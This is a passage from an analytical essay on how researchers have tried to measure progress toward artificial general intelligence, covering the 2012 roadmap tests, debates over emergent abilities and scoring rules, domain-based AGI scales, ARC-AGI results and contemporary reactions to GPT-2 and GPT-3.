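An outsider would barely notice the first two years of work. A narrow program that succeeds at its one task 40% of the time would outperform the whole system in every year but the last. The parts of a real system probably don't combine this neatly, since one part can often make up for another's weakness.

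But a failing project can look just like one that is slowly succeeding. If one part is stuck at zero, the product of all ten stays at zero, however much the other nine improve. Goertzel and Wigmore denied that they wanted to avoid testing, and said they would celebrate if somebody found a good measure. But even if the argument is sincere, accepting it leaves funders without the main evidence they could use to tell a slow success from a failure. Developers could restore some of that evidence by predicting how well each part should work alone, and which abilities should appear when they combine particular parts.

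A reader suggested measuring progress with the Hutter Prize, which rewards better compression of text from Wikipedia. Goertzel replied that people could make small gains by adjusting existing compressors and that large gains would need something like a human mind, but that intermediate progress might not be feasible. Burfoot's bet on text compression, made the same year, turned out to be closer to the truth. But the prize limits a program's size and running time, so large language models could not easily enter it.

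### The 2012 roadmap

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) was the most serious early attempt to agree on milestones. It grew out of a 2009 workshop in Tennessee, and its twelve authors included Goertzel and Joscha Bach. The paper described six kinds of test. Its end point, taken from Nilsson, was a machine that could do most of the work people are paid for. It arranged the tests by stages of child development but did not specify which abilities a machine should acquire first, because rival projects were building them in different orders.

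They worried that someone could pass by writing a separate narrow program for each task, plus a switch to choose between them. To prevent this, they proposed setting a few dozen related tasks in surroundings the developers had not seen, such as an arbitrary preschool. They suggested that good results on tasks covering 25% of their list of abilities would be interesting progress, 50% would be very substantial, and 90% would mean a system was almost there. These thresholds fit poorly with the argument Goertzel had made a year earlier, which implies that a system might score almost nothing until it was nearly complete.

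| Test | An early partial success | Narrow or general? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn unfamiliar video games | DQN on Atari games, 2013 | narrow, trained separately on each game | general models do well |
| Understand stories and scenes | programs that found answers in a paragraph, 2018 | narrow | general models handle text very well, film less reliably |
| Pass the school reading curriculum | the same programs | narrow | general models can do most of the written work |
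| Learn in a high-school classroom | Aristo, on a science exam, 2019 | narrow, with a general language model inside | general models pass exams, but there is no sign of the full classroom test |
| Learn in a preschool | language models, on questions about beliefs | general | no sign of the full test with a robot |
| Make coffee in a strange house | a humanoid with a familiar machine, 2024 | narrow | partly done |
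| Do most paid work | none | neither | not done |

In the video game test, a system receives only the picture, the sound and a controller, and has to learn games its developers did not know about. DQN did not pass because its team trained a new copy for each game. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. It also beat a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. Neither game was completely unfamiliar, since Pokémon guides are common online and Slay the Spire 2 is the sequel to a well-known game.

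The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a better test because its designers invented the environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of the levels, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested. A general system therefore came first on the version of the task that Adams and colleagues had in mind.

In reading, narrow programs came before general ones. In January 2018, programs from Alibaba and Microsoft matched the human score on a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where the answer was always a phrase in the paragraph. A few months earlier, Robin Jia and Percy Liang at Stanford had shown that adding a misleading sentence to the paragraph cut the average score of sixteen such programs from 75% to 36%.

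Aristo, a system from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is harder to classify. In 2019 it correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on a New York eighth-grade science exam. The best system of 2016 had scored under 60%. Aristo's developers built it for exams, but much of the improvement came from adding language models that other people had trained on general text.

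One task designed for preschoolers is also used to test whether machines understand that people can hold false beliefs. Ben puts a ball in a red box, Sam leaves the room, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. The question is where Sam thinks the ball is. Language models were answering such questions by 2023, but the psychologist Tomer Ullman found that GPT-3.5 often failed when he changed a detail, such as by making the container transparent. Current models fail much less often after such changes.

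The coffee test, from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is the least like a conversation with a chatbot. A robot must go to a stranger's door, explain itself, find the kitchen, and make coffee the way the householder likes it. It can ask questions but can't get physical help. Adams and colleagues thought this test extremely hard to cheat at, because the only affordable solution would be a robot that could learn any similar chore.

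Robot makers began with much easier versions of the coffee test. In January 2024, the company Figure showed a humanoid operating a pod coffee machine after about ten hours of training. *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a worker who spends up to eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoids. Tests in unfamiliar homes came later. In September 2026, the head of Figure announced that its robot had done tasks in 30 rented homes without any new training (Adcock, 2026). *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison* (Bernard, 2026) describes the work as cleaning. Apple trained its HALO system in 1,000 virtual homes, and *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports a 91% success rate in unfamiliar real homes. There is no public sign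 that any robot has passed the full coffee test.

General models may still produce capable robots before specialised models do. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, note that OpenAI's Astra, which wasn't designed for robots, beat the best specialised robot models at handling objects. However, when the researchers put Claude models in charge of a simulated robot, the models often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers had designed the scenarios to provoke failures, but the same models nearly always behaved well when they read the situation as text.

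Goertzel and Wigmore were right that narrow programs would usually win the easy versions of these tests, but they were too pessimistic about incomplete general systems. Current models have obvious gaps, yet they already do better than narrow programs on most of the language tasks and on unfamiliar games.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. They called these abilities "emergent". For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion weights got almost no simple arithmetic problems right, while larger versions did much better. These results looked like the pattern Goertzel and Wigmore had described, and they suggested that a dangerous ability might also arrive without warning.

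Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford argued in 2023 that language models seemed to gain abilities suddenly largely because of how their answers were scored. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and gets credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, so it would probably score zero on a test of a hundred questions. At 80% per step, it would be correct 11% of the time (0.8^10), and at 95%, it would be correct 60% of the time.

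"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, and the improvement became gradual. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the reported sudden abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. The paper also made ordinary image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

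The calculation is the same as in the toy example of the ten-part mind, but the cause is different. An examiner can reveal hidden progress in arithmetic by giving partial credit, but a new marking scheme won't reveal progress towards a mind if its parts are useless separately.

Wei replied that people often care about the strict score. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying improvement is smooth. There is also evidence that scoring does not explain every case. In 2024 researchers at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI found that models did no better than chance on several tests until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even under scores that gave partial credit.

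An ability that seems to appear suddenly can still be predictable. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it forecast the model's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with up to 1,000 times less computation. The team averaged the logarithms of the success rates. If a problem has ten equally hard steps, each with success rate p, the success rate for the whole problem is p^10. The logarithm of that is ten times log p, so gradual improvement in each step produces a gradual change in the measure. However, OpenAI said some abilities remained hard to predict.

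The sharpest rise in benchmark scores in 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Later that year, the press compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two models were run with different software around them. With the same software, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

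The gap between weak and strong models is much smaller on ARC-AGI-2, an older puzzle benchmark, than on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 91.3%. On ARC-AGI-3 they score 2.55% and 97.46%, possibly because it requires long sequences of actions. If a task took a hundred actions and one mistake ruined it, a model that was right 95% of the time would succeed in 0.6% of attempts, and one that was right 99.9% of the time would succeed in 90%. In practice models can often recover from a mistake, and the surrounding software may also explain some of the gap.

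### Measuring the parts separately

In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for two models on the ten domains of their definition.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
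| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

On this scale, partial progress is easy to see. GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's, but neither model could store new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still forget everything it learned, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that a system unable to retain new information between sessions should be called generally intelligent.

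*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combines the same scores in a way that penalises weak domains. One of its formulas is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The choice of formula can make the same improvement look small or large. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 3 points and nothing else changed, the ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%.

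Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A number a hundred times smaller would have given about 10%, so the figure means little. The final measure averages over a range of stricter and looser formulas and gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. Fourati supports this measure by noting that GPT-5 scored only 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support because the two percentages measure different things. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on the same puzzles about a year later, but that doesn't mean it has 96% of human cognitive abilities.

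An August 2026 copy of Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Gary Marcus, one of those colleagues, objected in September that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" when he announced AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticises Marcus for then arguing from a different list, the ten requirements in a bet he had made, some of which seem closer to superintelligence. If so, even one of the people who wrote the definition did not rely on it to judge whether AGI had arrived.

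Google DeepMind proposed another measure in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Shane Legg co-wrote, also lists ten abilities, but the two proposals differ in several ways.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human standard | a well-educated adult | a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school |
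| Result | a total and a profile | a profile |
| Speed | a tenth of the total | measured separately |
| Social skills | spread across other domains | one of the ten abilities |
| Outside tools | can hide a weakness | part of the system, if people taking the test get them too |
| Scores for real models | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | none in the paper |

The disagreement about tools matters most. Suppose an assistant cannot change its own weights but saves notes about each user and reads them before every conversation. Under DeepMind's approach, the notes could count as the system's memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would say that the notes hide its lack of memory. Burnell and colleagues recognise the problem, noting that a system that looks up historical facts online isn't showing that it remembers them. The same question applies to GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, because the higher one came from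 using software that preserved the model's earlier reasoning.

A system that scores above the median on all ten abilities in DeepMind's human standard does better than most people would. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would score above the median on all ten (0.5^10). In people they are related, so the real share would be higher, though probably well below half.

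*Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a $200,000 contest to design tests for learning, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), attention, planning and self-control, and social understanding. Google considered these abilities, which make up half of its list, to have the largest gaps in testing.

Both proposals borrow from research on people, and Goertzel had given a reason for caution in 2011. People who are good at verbal analogies tend to be good at many other useful things, so a short analogy test reveals a lot about a person. But the programs that could solve such analogies at the time had no other useful abilities. Testing many abilities directly reduces this problem, but a high score on one task still predicts less about a machine than about a person.

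### How people judged GPT-2 and GPT-3

A measure designed in hindsight can make GPT-4 look like a milestone. What people said between 2018 and 2020 is better evidence of whether language models would have seemed like one at the time.

Researchers in language processing recognised an advance almost immediately. In July 2018 one of them, Sebastian Ruder, wrote that the field's "ImageNet moment" had arrived, because models trained on general text were improving results across many tasks. He did not claim to have found a path to AGI.

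OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages from February 2019. It was poor at summarising and translation, and its English-to-French translations scored slightly worse than replacing each word from a bilingual word list. Narrow programs were far better, as Goertzel and Wigmore would have expected. The blogger Scott Alexander still called GPT-2 a step toward general intelligence that February, mainly because it had picked up skills that nobody had set out to teach it. Marcus disagreed in January 2020, citing examples in which the model lost track of simple quantities as evidence that predicting words does not lead to understanding.

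Opinion was just as divided about GPT-3. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, it scored about 72 when its instructions included a few examples, compared with 89 for the best system trained specifically for those tasks. In July 2020, the philosopher David Chalmers thought it suggested a possible path to AGI. Altman, whose company had built it, said the hype was "way too much" and called GPT-3 a very early glimpse of what was coming. Goertzel thought it was impressive but not a route to AGI. In October, LeCun compared enlarging language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon, much as Stuart Dreyfus had once compared AI to climbing a tree to get there.

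GPT-3 met one requirement of the 2012 roadmap, that a new task should not require reprogramming. But it failed the requirement to keep learning as people used it, and it had no body or surroundings to act in. Goertzel had written in 2008 that systems taught purely through text might need quite different tests from his preschool ones. The tests AGI researchers had prepared were therefore a poor fit for the first kind of system to become general.

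The people who called GPT-2 a step toward AGI had better evidence than those who had said the same of Watson. IBM's engineers had built Watson to answer quiz questions, and it needed extensive reprogramming to do anything else. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 only to predict text, then tested four sizes of the model on tasks such as reading and translation. The larger versions generally did better, though even the largest often did poorly. Most of the criticism focused on the poor results, and few people at the time paid as much attention to the improvement with size.
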